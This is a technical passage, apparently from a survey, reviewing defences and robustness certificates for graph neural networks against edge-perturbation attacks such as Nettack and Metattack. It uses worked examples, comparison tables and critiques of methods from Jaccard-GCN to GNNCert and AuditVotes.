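where $M_{11}$ is the number of features that both nodes have, and $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ count the features that only one of them has. The formula ignores features that neither node has. Any one paper contains few of the 1,433 words in Cora's vocabulary, so counting shared absences would make almost all papers look alike.

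Suppose one paper contains the words "neural", "network", "gradient", "image" and "training", and a paper it cites contains "neural", "network", "gradient", "speech", "audio" and "signal". They share three of eight distinct words, so their similarity is 3/8, or 0.375. A second cited paper contains "protein", "enzyme", "cell" and "folding". It shares no words with the citing paper, so their similarity is 0. With a threshold of 0.05, the filter keeps the first citation and deletes the second.

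Wu and colleagues deleted only edges with a similarity of exactly 0, so one shared word is enough to keep an edge. For example, two papers with 20 words each and one word in common have a similarity of 1/39, or about 0.026. This rule keeps their edge, but a threshold of 0.05 removes it.

The filter can undo only part of an attack. In one case, Nettack attacked a node with three neighbours by deleting its edge to a node with a similarity of 0.113 and adding edges to two nodes with which it shared no words. Jaccard-GCN would delete both new edges, but it cannot restore the one Nettack deleted.

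In the main test, Wu and colleagues attacked 40 target nodes and retrained the model after each attack. Under Nettack, an undefended GCN classified one target in 40 correctly on both Cora-ML and Citeseer. With the filter, it classified 60% correctly on Cora-ML and 77.5% on Citeseer. Accuracy on the clean graphs changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. The filter worked about as well against three other attacks, which they took as a sign that its effectiveness did not depend on the attack.

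### SVD-GCN: keeping only the broad pattern of links

SVD-GCN looks for attacks in the links alone. It uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

$$A = \sum_{i} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

Each product $u_i v_i^\top$ is one pattern, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is its strength. Strong patterns describe broad structure, such as large communities, while weak ones describe local detail. SVD-GCN keeps only the $r$ strongest patterns and trains a GCN on the resulting matrix $A_r$. Entezari and colleagues compare this to saving an image as a JPEG, which can remove an attacker's changes along with the fine detail.

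They also derive a condition for the defence to work. In a direct attack on a node of degree $d$, Nettack makes $d + 2$ changes, all of them around that node. If they are all edge changes, they form a star, and the largest singular value of a star with $n$ edges is $\sqrt{n}$. Entezari and colleagues argue that truncation removes the attack if

$$\sigma_r > \sqrt{d + 2}$$

For a target with seven neighbours, $\sigma_r$ must exceed 3. With $r = 10$, they estimate that fewer than 0.4% of nodes in each of their three graphs have too many links for the condition to hold. But the condition compares only strengths. If an added edge fits one of the ten strongest patterns, part of it remains after the truncation. Mujkanovic and colleagues later built an attack that exploits this weakness.

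Entezari and colleagues tested the defence with $r = 10$ against direct Nettack attacks that changed both edges and features, and also truncated the feature matrix. On Citeseer, SVD-GCN classified 64% of the attacked targets correctly, compared with 2% for an undefended GCN. It reached 59% on Cora-ML and 62% on PolBlogs. On clean graphs, truncation lowered accuracy on the targets by 3 to 6 percentage points.

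Entezari and colleagues also designed an attack against their own defence, which was unusual at the time. LowBlow takes Nettack's changes and replaces some of their strongest patterns with those of the original graph, so that truncation no longer removes the changes. It reduced SVD-GCN to between 31% and 38% on the three graphs. They set this result aside because LowBlow failed Nettack's test for unnoticeable changes. When they kept only changes that passed, the attack again affected mainly the weak patterns. Because the test is so strict, this is a weak reason for confidence in the defence.

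### Pro-GNN: learning a cleaner graph during training

Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN clean the graph once, without regard to the classification task. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, proposed Pro-GNN, which learns a new adjacency matrix $S$ together with the model's weights $\theta$. It minimises

$$\lVert A - S \rVert_F^2 + \alpha \lVert S \rVert_1 + \beta \lVert S \rVert_* + \lambda\, \mathrm{tr}(X^\top \hat{L} X) + \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{GNN}}(\theta, S, X, y)$$

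where $A$ is the graph as received, possibly after an attack, and $S$ must be symmetric with entries between 0 and 1.

The first term keeps $S$ close to $A$. The second adds up the entries of $S$, which favours a graph with few edges. The third, the nuclear norm, adds up the singular values, which favours a matrix made up of only a few strong patterns. The fourth, where $\hat{L}$ is the normalised Laplacian of $S$, penalises differences between the features of linked nodes. Apart from a correction for degree, each edge adds to the penalty its weight times the squared distance between the features at its two ends. The last term is the ordinary training loss. The numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the relative importance of the terms.

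The algorithm starts with $S = A$ and alternates between the graph and the model:

1. It takes a gradient step on $S$ for the three terms that have usable gradients.
2. It subtracts a constant from every singular value of $S$, stopping at zero, which removes weak patterns.
3. It shrinks every entry in the same way. With a constant of 0.05, an edge of weight 0.90 drops to 0.85 and an edge of weight 0.03 disappears.
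4. It makes $S$ symmetric again and clips its entries to between 0 and 1.
5. It trains the GNN on the new $S$ for a few steps.

Step 2 needs a full decomposition of the matrix every time, which makes Pro-GNN very slow to train and confines it to small graphs.

Jin and colleagues tested Pro-GNN mainly against Metattack, with 10% of the nodes labelled. After the attack changed 25% of Cora's edges, a GCN reached 47.5% accuracy and Pro-GNN reached 69.7%. Without the smoothness term, Pro-GNN reached only 56.5%, so much of the gain in the heaviest attack came from feature similarity between linked nodes, which Jaccard-GCN also uses. The smoothness term could not be used on PolBlogs, which has no node features, but the remaining terms still raised accuracy from 73.1% to 93.3% when Metattack changed 5% of the edges.

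### RGCN and GNNGuard: trusting some neighbours less

A model can also keep every edge and give some of them less weight. In August 2019, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, presented RGCN, and they believed it to be the first study of how to defend a GCN. RGCN represents each node as a Gaussian distribution with a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $\sigma_j$ for every feature, in place of a single list of numbers. A high variance means that the model is unsure about the node, perhaps because an attacker has given it contradictory neighbours. When a layer averages over neighbours, it multiplies neighbour $j$'s contribution by

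$$\alpha_j = \exp(-\gamma \sigma_j)$$

with $\gamma = 1$ in the experiments. A feature with a variance of 0.1 keeps 90% of its usual weight, and one with a variance of 2 keeps 14%. Before the final prediction, the model draws a random sample from each node's distribution.

Zhu and colleagues showed that the variances of attacked nodes rise as Nettack makes more changes, but only slightly. The averages they plot stay below 0.26, and a variance of 0.26 still leaves a weight of 0.77. RGCN was more accurate than a GCN and a graph attention network under random edges, RL-S2V and Nettack, but it did poorly in other researchers' tests.

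One of those tests appears in the paper that introduced GNNGuard. Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, use the same clue as Jaccard-GCN but apply it inside every layer of the network. GNNGuard computes the cosine similarity $s_{uv}$ between the current representations of node $u$ and each neighbour $v$, and turns it into a weight:

$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{w} s_{uw}} \cdot \frac{N_u}{N_u + 1}, \qquad \alpha_{uu} = \frac{1}{N_u + 1}$$

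The sum runs over $u$'s neighbours, and $N_u$ is the number of neighbours with a nonzero similarity. Take the spammer's account from the earlier example, with its own score of 0.2, two neighbours with scores of 0.6 and 0.4, and a new neighbour with a score of −1.4. If the three neighbours have similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, their weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.05, and the account itself has a weight of 0.25. The weighted average is

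$$0.25(0.2) + 0.4(0.6) + 0.3(0.4) + 0.05(-1.4) = 0.34,$$

so the model still assigns class A, whereas the plain average was −0.05.

GNNGuard then feeds the two weights of each edge, $\alpha_{uv}$ and $\alpha_{vu}$, into a small learned function. If the output is below a threshold, it removes the edge by setting its weight to zero. Finally, it mixes each layer's weights with those of the previous layer so that the graph does not change abruptly between layers.

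Zhang and Zitnik tested GNNGuard on direct Nettack poisoning with a budget equal to the target's degree. On Cora, a GCN classified 25.0% of the targets correctly without a defence, 21.5% with RGCN, 47.5% with SVD-GCN, 52.5% with Jaccard-GCN and 70.5% with GNNGuard. They reported that GNNGuard outperformed earlier defences by an average of 15.3% across five kinds of GNN and four graphs. In one example from ogbn-arxiv, four fake citations to papers on artificial intelligence made a model misclassify a paper on internet technology, and GNNGuard restored the correct answer.

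The GNNGuard paper describes its defended models as performing about as well as unattacked models, but the comparison seems to use different nodes. The targets were all nodes that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy on them before the attack should have been near 100%. The paper reports 82.6% for the unattacked GCN on Cora, which looks like its accuracy over the whole test set. On ogbn-arxiv, GNNGuard raised a GCN's accuracy on the targets only from 23.5% to 42.5%.

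### Soft Medoid and Soft Median: a more robust average

A plain average has no protection against extreme values, since one neighbour with a large enough score can move it anywhere. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, treat added edges as outliers in a sample and borrow a remedy from robust statistics. The medoid of a set of points is the member with the smallest total distance to the others. Choosing a single member is an abrupt operation that gives poor gradients for training, so the Soft Medoid uses a weighted average in which central points have the most weight:

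$$t(X) = \sum_i s_i x_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_j \lVert x_j - x_i \rVert\right)}{\sum_q \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_j \lVert x_j - x_q \rVert\right)}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how sharply the weights fall. The result approaches the medoid as $T$ goes to zero and the plain average as $T$ grows.

In the spammer example, the scores 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and −1.4 have total distances of 2.2, 2.6, 2.2 and 5.4. With $T = 1$, their weights are about 0.37, 0.25, 0.37 and 0.015, and the weighted average is 0.35. Replacing the −1.4 with −100 would not help the attacker, because such a distant point has almost no weight.

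The breakdown point of an average is the smallest share of its inputs that someone must corrupt to move the result arbitrarily far. As the number of inputs grows, the breakdown point of the plain average approaches zero. Geisler and colleagues prove that for the Soft Medoid it approaches one half, the best possible value, at any finite temperature $T$. If a group of corrupted points moves off to a distance $p$, the weight of each one relative to a clean point shrinks like $e^{-kp/T}$, where $k$ is the number of clean points minus the number of corrupted ones. The corrupted points therefore lose all influence as $p$ grows, as long as they are in the minority.

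The theorem limits how far the average can move, but even a small movement can change a prediction. It also gives little protection to nodes with few links. The spammer's account has three inputs, including itself, so three new edges would supply half of its inputs. Even so, Geisler and colleagues report the largest improvement for low-degree nodes, whose robustness to edge changes rose by a factor of 8. Over all nodes, robustness rose by a factor of 3 on Cora ML and 5.5 on Citeseer. These ratios are hard to compare with the accuracies in the other papers.

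The Soft Medoid compares every pair of a node's neighbours, so its computation grows with the square of the node's degree. The Soft Median, which followed in 2021, starts from the median instead. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe it as a median made smooth enough for training by differentiable sorting.

### The defences compared with ignoring the graph

The Pro-GNN paper contains the fullest comparison from this period. The table shows the accuracy Jin and colleagues measured on Cora after Metattack. The last column gives the baseline that ignores the graph.

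| Share of edges changed | GCN | RGCN | SVD-GCN | Jaccard-GCN | Pro-GNN | Graph-blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.5% | 83.1% | 80.6% | 82.1% | 83.0% | 62.1% |
| 5% | 76.6% | 77.4% | 78.4% | 79.1% | 82.3% | 62.1% |
| 10% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 71.5% | 75.2% | 79.0% | 62.1% |
| 25% | 47.5% | 50.5% | 52.1% | 60.8% | 69.7% | 62.1% |

At a 5% perturbation rate, every defence helped, though RGCN gained less than one percentage point over the plain GCN. At 25%, or about 1,270 changes, only Pro-GNN beat the graph-blind model. The same was true on Citeseer and Pubmed. SVD-GCN's weak results are consistent with its design, which came from studying Nettack, a local attack, whereas Metattack is global.

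### Where the assumption of homophily fails

Jaccard-GCN, GNNGuard and Pro-GNN's smoothness term all assume that linked nodes resemble each other. In a graph with heterophily, where linked nodes tend to differ, a similarity filter would delete many genuine edges, such as those between spam accounts and the ordinary users they mostly follow.

Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GJDNet*, measured the similarity of linked nodes before and after attacks on homophilic and heterophilic graphs. In homophilic graphs, the attacks added edges between dissimilar nodes, as the early papers had found. In heterophilic graphs, they added edges between similar nodes, so a filter that removes edges between dissimilar nodes would keep the attacker's edges and remove real ones.

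Zhang and Zitnik claimed success on heterophilic graphs. They generated graphs of 1,000 nodes in which a node's class is its structural role, such as its position in a house-shaped group of nodes. Instead of comparing nodes by their features, they compared them by the small link patterns around each node. Under Nettack, GNNGuard raised a GCN's accuracy from 38.5% to 71.5%. But they could choose a suitable measure because they knew how the graphs were made. The operator of a real network would have to find one without knowing which edges an attacker had added.

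The other defences make different assumptions. SVD-GCN needs a graph with a few strong patterns of links. The Soft Medoid needs most of a node's neighbours to resemble one another, which can be true even when they don't resemble the node itself.

### How the problem looked in 2020

By the end of 2020, most papers on defences described the problem as tractable. Attacks had recognisable signatures, filters that needed little computation recovered much of the lost accuracy, and each new method beat the previous ones. Entezari and colleagues wrote that their method successfully defends against unnoticeable attacks in general. Geisler and colleagues were more cautious, writing that defences against structure attacks "remain an unsolved topic" and that attackers had often bypassed heuristic defences for image classifiers.

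Nearly all the evidence that these defences worked came from attacks that researchers had computed on an undefended model. Nettack does not penalise dissimilar features when it scores an edge, so it often uses its limited changes on edges that Jaccard-GCN deletes. Wu and colleagues' four attacks all shared this tendency, but that is little evidence of what an attacker who knows about the filter would do. Such an attacker could consider only nodes that share a word or two with the target, and would still have many to choose from. Mujkanovic and colleagues later surveyed 49 defences and found that almost none had been tested against an adaptive attack. Their own adaptive attacks removed most of the gains of the seven defences they tested.

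## 2019–2025: Proofs that an edge change cannot alter a prediction

The defences of 2019 and 2020 had held up against known attacks, but a better attack might still defeat them. A certificate proves that no attack within a given budget can change a given prediction, because it covers every graph the attacker could produce. The first certificates for edge changes assumed that the trained model was fixed, so they covered only evasion attacks. Guarantees for poisoned training data came later.

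A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. A model that puts every node in class A is useless, yet all of its predictions can be certified. Certified accuracy therefore counts only certified predictions that are correct. Some papers instead report the certified ratio, the share of nodes with certified predictions, whether right or wrong.

### The worst graph for a PageRank model

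Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, gave the first certificate for changes to a graph's structure. It covers models whose class scores are a linear function of personalised PageRank, a measure of how close every other node is to a chosen node $t$. In personalised PageRank, a walker starts at $t$ and at each step follows a random outgoing link with probability $\alpha$ (0.85 in most of their experiments) or otherwise jumps back to $t$. The PageRank $\pi_t(u)$ is the share of time the walker spends at node $u$.

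Their main example is a GNN called π-PPNP. It first computes class scores $H_u$ for every node from that node's features alone, and then averages them with the PageRank weights:

$$Z_t = \sum_u \pi_t(u)\, H_u$$

An edge change affects only the weights, so the differences $H_{u,y} - H_{u,c}$ stay fixed. The margin between the predicted class $y$ and another class $c$ is a weighted average of these differences, and the attacker wants to move weight to nodes $u$ where the difference is low.

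To find the worst graph, Bojchevski and Günnemann treat the attack as a Markov decision process, a standard model of someone who makes a choice in each state so as to collect the most reward over time. The nodes are the states. At each node $u$ the walker collects a reward of $r_u = H_{u,c} - H_{u,y}$, and the attacker chooses which links leave each node. The algorithm, policy iteration, works as follows:

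1. For the current graph, compute a value $x_i$ for every node. It equals the node's own reward plus $\alpha$ times the average value of the nodes it links to.
2. At each node, compare that average with the value of every possible link target. Adding a link to a node above the average helps the attacker, and so does deleting a link to a node below it. Select the most useful changes to the original graph, up to the node's own budget.
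3. Apply the selected changes and repeat until the selection stays the same.

The best choice at a node does not depend on where the walk began, so one run for each pair of classes yields the worst margins for all nodes. If the worst margin is positive, no allowed change can alter the prediction, and if it is negative, the algorithm has found a graph that does alter it. The result is therefore exact for this model and this kind of budget, with the upper and lower bounds on robustness coinciding. With 10,000 edges under the attacker's control, the algorithm took a few seconds.

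This exactness depends on each node having a separate budget. If the attacker has one budget for the whole graph, a change at one node leaves fewer for the others. Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that finding the worst graph is then NP-hard, so they solve an easier problem that gives a lower bound on the worst margin. A positive bound still certifies the node, but a node with a negative bound may still be robust.

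In tests on Cora-ML and Citeseer, many more nodes were certifiably robust when the attacker could only delete edges than when the attacker could also add them. Nodes surrounded by nodes of their own class were the most robust. Lowering $\alpha$, which shortens the walks and gives distant nodes less weight, increased the number of certified nodes and reduced accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Training the model to increase its worst-case margins raised the share of certified nodes by about 13% at the budget used in training.

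The guarantee covers only PageRank models and some simpler methods that spread labels or features over a graph, not GCNs. It also treats edges as directed, so changing an undirected edge counts as two changes. In the experiments, the attacker could not change the edges of one spanning tree, a minimal set of edges that keeps the graph connected. On Cora-ML, such a tree contains about a third of all edges.

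### GCNs under edge deletions

A GCN is harder to analyse because it uses the edges in every layer. In a two-layer model, deleting one edge changes the weights of nearby edges in both layers, so the second layer multiplies changed weights by hidden values that have also changed.

Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations*, express the worst case as a bilinear program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns are multiplied together. They solve it by branch and bound, which splits the range of possible values into parts and computes a lower bound on the margin in each. The method sets aside the parts where the bound is high enough and splits the others again. They report that the resulting bounds certify up to twice as many nodes as a standard linear relaxation.

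Unlike the PageRank method, this certificate covers the standard GCN. However, it protects only against edge deletions, and most of the early attacks relied on additions. It works best when each node has its own limit on changes and gives looser guarantees under a single limit for the whole graph. A different architecture would need a new derivation.

### Randomised smoothing

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, avoid analysing the network at all. Randomised smoothing, which researchers had developed for image classifiers, turns any model $f$ into a more stable model $g$ by adding noise to the input many times and taking a majority vote:

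$$g(G) = \arg\max_y \; \Pr\big(f(\phi(G)) = y\big)$$

Here $\phi(G)$ is a randomly altered copy of the graph $G$. Changing a few edges has a limited effect on the distribution of these copies, so it can shift only a limited share of the votes. The argument uses only the model's votes, so it holds for any GNN and for classifying both nodes and whole graphs. *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (2020) introduced a second smoothing certificate for GNNs the same year.

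Earlier noise schemes for binary data flipped every entry with the same probability, which destroys the structure of a sparse graph. In Cora-ML, about one pair of nodes in 500 has an edge, and the average node has six neighbours. A flip probability of 0.01 would delete almost none of these edges but would give each node about 28 random new ones. The probability cannot be much smaller, because the guarantees come from the noise. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore delete each existing edge with one probability, $p_-$, and add each missing edge with another, $p_+$. This lets them delete most of the edges while adding very few.

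#### Bounding the vote after deletions

If $p_- = 0.6$, $p_+ = 0$ and the attacker deletes $r$ edges, the noise also deletes all $r$ of those edges in a fraction $0.6^r$ of the noisy copies of the original graph. These copies look the same as noisy copies of the attacked graph. The other copies keep at least one of the $r$ edges, so the noise could not produce them from the attacked graph.

Let $p$ be the top class's share of the vote on the original graph. In the worst case for the defender, the top class won every copy of the second kind, and those votes disappear after the attack. The top class must still have won at least $p - (1 - 0.6^r)$ of the vote from copies of the first kind, which make up the whole vote after the attack. Its new share is therefore at least

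$$\frac{p - (1 - 0.6^r)}{0.6^r}$$

and it keeps its majority if

$$p > 1 - \frac{0.6^r}{2}$$

The top class needs a vote share above 0.70 for one deletion and above 0.89 for three. With a share of 0.80, it would keep at least two thirds of the vote after one deletion.

#### Why additions are harder

If the attacker adds $r$ edges instead, no noisy copy of the original graph contains any of them. A noisy copy of the attacked graph lacks all of them with probability $0.6^r$, and the original vote gives no information about copies that contain an added edge. The guaranteed share is therefore $0.6^r p$. A certificate against one addition requires $0.6p > 0.5$, so $p$ must be above 0.83. With two additions, the guaranteed share is at most 0.36 even if the original vote was unanimous, so no node can have a certificate. Raising $p_-$ to 0.8 allows certificates against up to three additions, but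 the model then has to classify nodes with only a fifth of their edges.

A positive $p_+$ helps because some of the original votes then come from graphs that contain the attacker's edges. The table shows how often a noisy copy contains the two new edges when $p_+ = 0.01$.

| New edges in the copy | Copies of the original graph | Copies of the attacked graph |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98.01% | 36% |
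| One | 1.98% | 48% |
| Both | 0.01% | 16% |

A top class with 98.6% of the vote must have won at least 30% of the copies that contain one of the two new edges, even if it won every copy that contains neither. Those copies make up 48% in the last column, and 30% of that is about 14%. Adding the 36% in the first row gives the class just enough for a majority.

The next table gives the vote share that a class needs when $p_- = 0.6$.

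| Edge changes | Deletions, $p_+ = 0$ | Additions, $p_+ = 0$ | Additions, $p_+ = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.833 | 0.825 |
| 2 | 0.820 | impossible | 0.986 |
| 3 | 0.892 | impossible | 0.990 |

But adding edges at a rate of $p_+ = 0.01$ gives every node in Cora-ML 28 random neighbours. In a test that combined changes to edges and features, Bojchevski and colleagues added edges at a rate of only $2 \times 10^{-5}$, or about 80 in the whole graph, and deleted them with probability 0.4. At these rates, a certificate against even one addition requires a vote share above 0.99998. The defender therefore has to choose between keeping the graph intact enough for the model to use and getting a useful guarantee against additions.

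#### The general bound and its cost

The same reasoning works for any mix of $r_a$ additions and $r_d$ deletions. Only the pairs that the attacker changes matter, because the noise on every other pair has the same distribution before and after the attack. Let $q$ be the number of changed pairs that the noise flips in the original graph. Every noisy graph with the same $q$ is more likely to have come from the original graph than from the attacked one by the same factor:

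$$\eta_q = \left(\frac{1 - p_+}{p_-}\right)^{r_a} \left(\frac{1 - p_-}{p_+}\right)^{r_d} \left(\frac{p_+}{1 - p_+} \cdot \frac{p_-}{1 - p_-}\right)^{q}$$

To find the worst case, the algorithm assigns the top class's votes first to the graphs with the highest $\eta_q$, which become rarest after the attack, and continues until it has used up the share $p$. There are only $r_a + r_d + 1$ values of $q$, whatever the size of the graph. An earlier method for binary data would have needed up to $n^4$ groups for a graph with $n$ nodes.

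The vote takes the most computation. Nobody can compute each class's exact share of the vote, so Bojchevski and colleagues sampled a million noisy graphs and used a statistical lower bound on the top class's share. Each certificate therefore holds with 99% confidence. Certifying all the test nodes in Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes, or about half a second per node.

The number of samples also limits how many changes a certificate can cover. If all one million votes go to one class, we can conclude with 99% confidence that its true share is above 0.999995. With $p_- = 0.6$ and $p_+ = 0$, that is enough to certify at most 22 deletions. With 10,000 votes and 99.9% confidence, the limit is 12.

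Bojchevski and colleagues trained their models on noisy graphs, since a model trained only on clean graphs would make inconsistent predictions on noisy ones. They left adversarial training for future work, and researchers took it up in 2023. Of the three architectures they tested, APPNP, a close relative of the PageRank model, was the most robust to edge changes and the least robust to feature changes. Additions were the hardest case for all three. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the models was really robust, especially to changes in structure.

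They also compared smoothing with the PageRank certificate on 50 nodes of Cora-ML, with the attacker limited to deletions, and smoothing certified significantly more nodes. However, the PageRank certificate applies to the original network, while smoothing certifies a majority vote over noisy copies of the graph. The comparison therefore shows that the smoothed model has stronger guarantees, not that smoothing gives a tighter analysis of the same model.

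#### What a deletion certificate offers against added edges

Bojchevski and colleagues argue that deletion certificates are useful when the operator sees only the graph that results from an attack. Suppose an attacker has added three edges. Deleting them would restore the clean graph, so if the prediction on the attacked graph is certified against any three deletions, it must match the prediction on the clean graph.

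The argument is valid for a model trained on clean data, but the operator has to guess how many edges the attacker added. The certified ratio on a clean graph is also a poor guide to how many nodes would keep their certificates after an attack, because the attacker's edges are likely to divide the vote. When a node loses its certificate this way, the operator at least learns that the prediction is unreliable. Attackers can also try directly to reduce the number of certified nodes, and later papers developed attacks of this kind.

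### Collective certificates

The certificates described so far cover one node at a time and allow the attacker to use the whole budget on it. Counting the nodes that pass gives a valid but very pessimistic bound for a global attack, because it allows the attacker to alter the graph differently for each node.

Suppose ten nodes lie far enough apart in a graph that no edge deletion can affect more than one of them, and each node's prediction is certified against two deletions but not three. If an attacker may delete six edges in total, none of the ten predictions can be certified individually. But changing each prediction takes at least three deletions, so the attacker can change at most two, and at least eight must stay the same.

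Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, turn this observation into an optimisation problem. Let $b_e$ be 1 if the attacker deletes edge $e$, and let $N_n$ be the set of edges that can influence node $n$. For a two-layer GNN these are the edges within two steps. Let $p_n$ be the smallest number of deletions for which node $n$ has no certificate, and let $t_n$ be 1 if the attacker might have changed its prediction. The attacker's problem is

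$$\max \sum_n t_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{e \in N_n} b_e \ge p_n t_n \;\text{ for every } n, \qquad \sum_e b_e \le \Delta$$

and every node that the solution leaves out counts as certified. A deletion near several nodes counts against all of them, so the gain is smaller when neighbourhoods overlap. Solving the problem exactly takes too long on large graphs. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore allow fractions, such as half a deletion, which can only help the attacker and so keeps the bound valid.

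On Citeseer, they raised the average number of feature deletions they could certify from 7 to 351. For edges, they combined the method with smoothing on Cora-ML and limited how many edges the attacker could delete at any one node. When the attacker could delete 1,000 edges in total, a limit of one per node more than doubled the certified ratio. The single-node certificate they started from cannot represent such a limit.

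Collective certificates have two weaknesses. They give the number of safe predictions without identifying them, so an operator learns nothing new about a particular account. They also offer no comparable gain against added edges. An attacker who can add edges can bring any node into the neighbourhood of any other, so every addition might influence every node. Schuchardt and colleagues consider additions less relevant in practice, but actual attacks suggest otherwise. Metattack, for example, made mostly additions.

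### Dividing the edges among voters

Smoothing gives probabilistic guarantees and needs thousands of samples. *GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the random noise with a fixed division of the graph. A hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking number, assigns each edge to one of $T$ groups based on the identifiers of its two ends. Each group forms a sub-graph with all the nodes and their features but only about $1/T$ of the edges. The model classifies each sub-graph separately, and a majority vote gives the final prediction.

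The hash depends only on the identifiers, so an attacker's new edge lands in one sub-graph and leaves the assignment of every other edge unchanged. A deletion also affects one sub-graph. Each edge change can therefore alter at most one vote, which reduces the winner's lead by at most two. If the top class has $N_A$ votes and the runner-up has $N_B$, the prediction is safe against any $M$ changes with

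$$M < \frac{N_A - N_B}{2}$$

With 20 sub-graphs and a vote of 15 to 5, no four edge changes can alter the result, because the vote would still be at least 11 to 9. A fifth change could produce a tie. The guarantee holds with certainty, covers additions and deletions equally, and requires 20 runs of the model instead of 10,000 or a million. It assumes that attackers cannot choose the identifiers.

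Xia and colleagues built GNNCert to classify whole graphs, and report that on eight datasets it significantly outperformed three earlier certificates, including the one by Bojchevski and colleagues. They also prove that deriving a better bound requires more information about the model. The same division also works for classifying single nodes, and *AGNNCert* (2025) extends it to attackers who add or delete nodes or change their features.

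In *AuditVotes*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested GNNCert on nodes of Cora-ML, with 20 sub-graphs. It classified 68.3% of the test nodes correctly on the clean graph, and 65.1% were both correct and certified against any seven edge changes. The gap is small because each sub-graph has only about 400 edges for 2,810 nodes, so most nodes in it have no neighbours. Most of the votes therefore come from the features alone, and edge changes have little effect. More sub-graphs would raise the maximum number of changes the certificate can cover, but would leave the model even fewer edges to learn from.

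The loss should be smaller on a denser graph. On a network of 2.4 million Amazon products with 62 million edges, Lai and colleagues report that AGNNCert with 100 groups had a clean accuracy of 84.2% and a certified accuracy of 83.4% against 20 edge changes.

### AuditVotes and the cost in accuracy

Adding more noise in smoothing strengthens the certificate but makes the model less accurate. Lai and colleagues try to repair each noisy graph before the model classifies it, a step they call augmentation. Their best version, SimAug, learns from the training graph to predict which pairs of nodes are likely to have an edge, using only the nodes' features. It then deletes the least likely edges from the noisy graph and adds the most likely missing ones, matching the number of changes to the amount of noise.

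Repairing the graphs before classifying them does not weaken the certificate, because smoothing works with any model, including one that first cleans its input. The repair itself takes almost no time, since the similarities need computing only once. On Cora-ML, training and certification with 10,000 samples was faster with SimAug (9 minutes 4 seconds) than without it (9 minutes 46 seconds), because the repaired graphs have fewer edges.

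The table shows accuracy on the clean graph and certified accuracy against 20 edge changes. Lai and colleagues tested nodes that were absent from the training graph. They used $p_- = 0.8$ and $p_+ = 0$ for deletions, and $p_- = 0.6$ and $p_+ = 0.2$ for additions.

| Graph and attack | Smoothing, clean | Smoothing, certified | With SimAug, clean | With SimAug, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, deletions | 70.0% | 51.7% | 73.8% | 60.8% |
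| Cora-ML, deletions | 78.1% | 48.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% |
| Pubmed, deletions | 78.8% | 58.7% | 80.0% | 66.2% |
| Citeseer, additions | 14.7% | 14.7% | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| Cora-ML, additions | 14.0% | 14.0% | 75.0% | 71.2% |
| Pubmed, additions | out of memory | out of memory | 80.0% | 80.0% |

For deletions, the repair raises certified accuracy by 7 to 13 percentage points and slightly improves clean accuracy. Twenty deletions is a large budget on these graphs because most nodes have fewer than twenty neighbours. For those nodes, a prediction that holds under any twenty deletions would also hold if the node lost every link.

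For edge additions, *AuditVotes* advertises a 409% improvement in certified accuracy on Cora-ML, but the comparison is with ordinary smoothing, which fails completely at this noise level. With $p_+ = 0.2$, each node receives about 560 random neighbours and keeps only two or three of its real ones. Ordinary smoothing's accuracy of 14.0% is what we would expect from a model that gives every node the same one of seven classes, and it does not fall under attack because such a model ignores its input.

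SimAug's high accuracy in the same conditions suggests that it relies much more on the features than on the original edges. After the noise, a linked pair has an edge with probability 0.4 and an unlinked pair has one with probability 0.2, so the noisy graph contains only weak evidence of the original links. The features then determine which edges stay. On Cora-ML, the repaired graphs are more homophilic than the original, scoring 0.92 compared with 0.85. On Citeseer and Pubmed, 20 additions do not reduce certified accuracy.

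The graph-blind baseline is therefore the right comparison, since its certified accuracy always equals its clean accuracy. The Metattack experiments of 2019 imply that a logistic regression on Citeseer's features reached between 65.4% and 71.5% accuracy with 10% of the nodes labelled. Lai and colleagues used somewhat more labels and certified 70.9% against additions and 60.8% against deletions, so an operator might get similar or better guarantees on Citeseer by ignoring the graph. SimAug may offer more on Cora-ML, where it certified 71.2% against additions, while the graph-blind model of Jin and colleagues reached 62.1% on the similar Cora graph.

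#### A problem with discarding uncertain votes

The second part of AuditVotes discards votes in which the model has little confidence and takes the majority of the rest. Combined with SimAug, this raised certified accuracy against 20 deletions on Cora-ML from 61.4% to 66.7%. It made almost no difference for additions. Lai and colleagues state a theorem that the certificate remains valid for any rule for discarding votes, as long as the rule depends only on the noisy graph.

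The theorem cannot hold in that form. Suppose $p_- = 0.6$ and $p_+ = 0$, and the model confidently votes for class A whenever a certain edge survives the noise, which happens in 40% of the samples. When the edge is missing, the model votes for class B, but with so little confidence that the filter keeps only one in a hundred of these votes. After filtering, 40% of the samples count as votes for A and 0.6% as votes for B, so A has 98.5% of the remaining votes, far above the 70% needed for a certificate against one deletion. But if the attacker deletes this edge, every remaining vote is for B.

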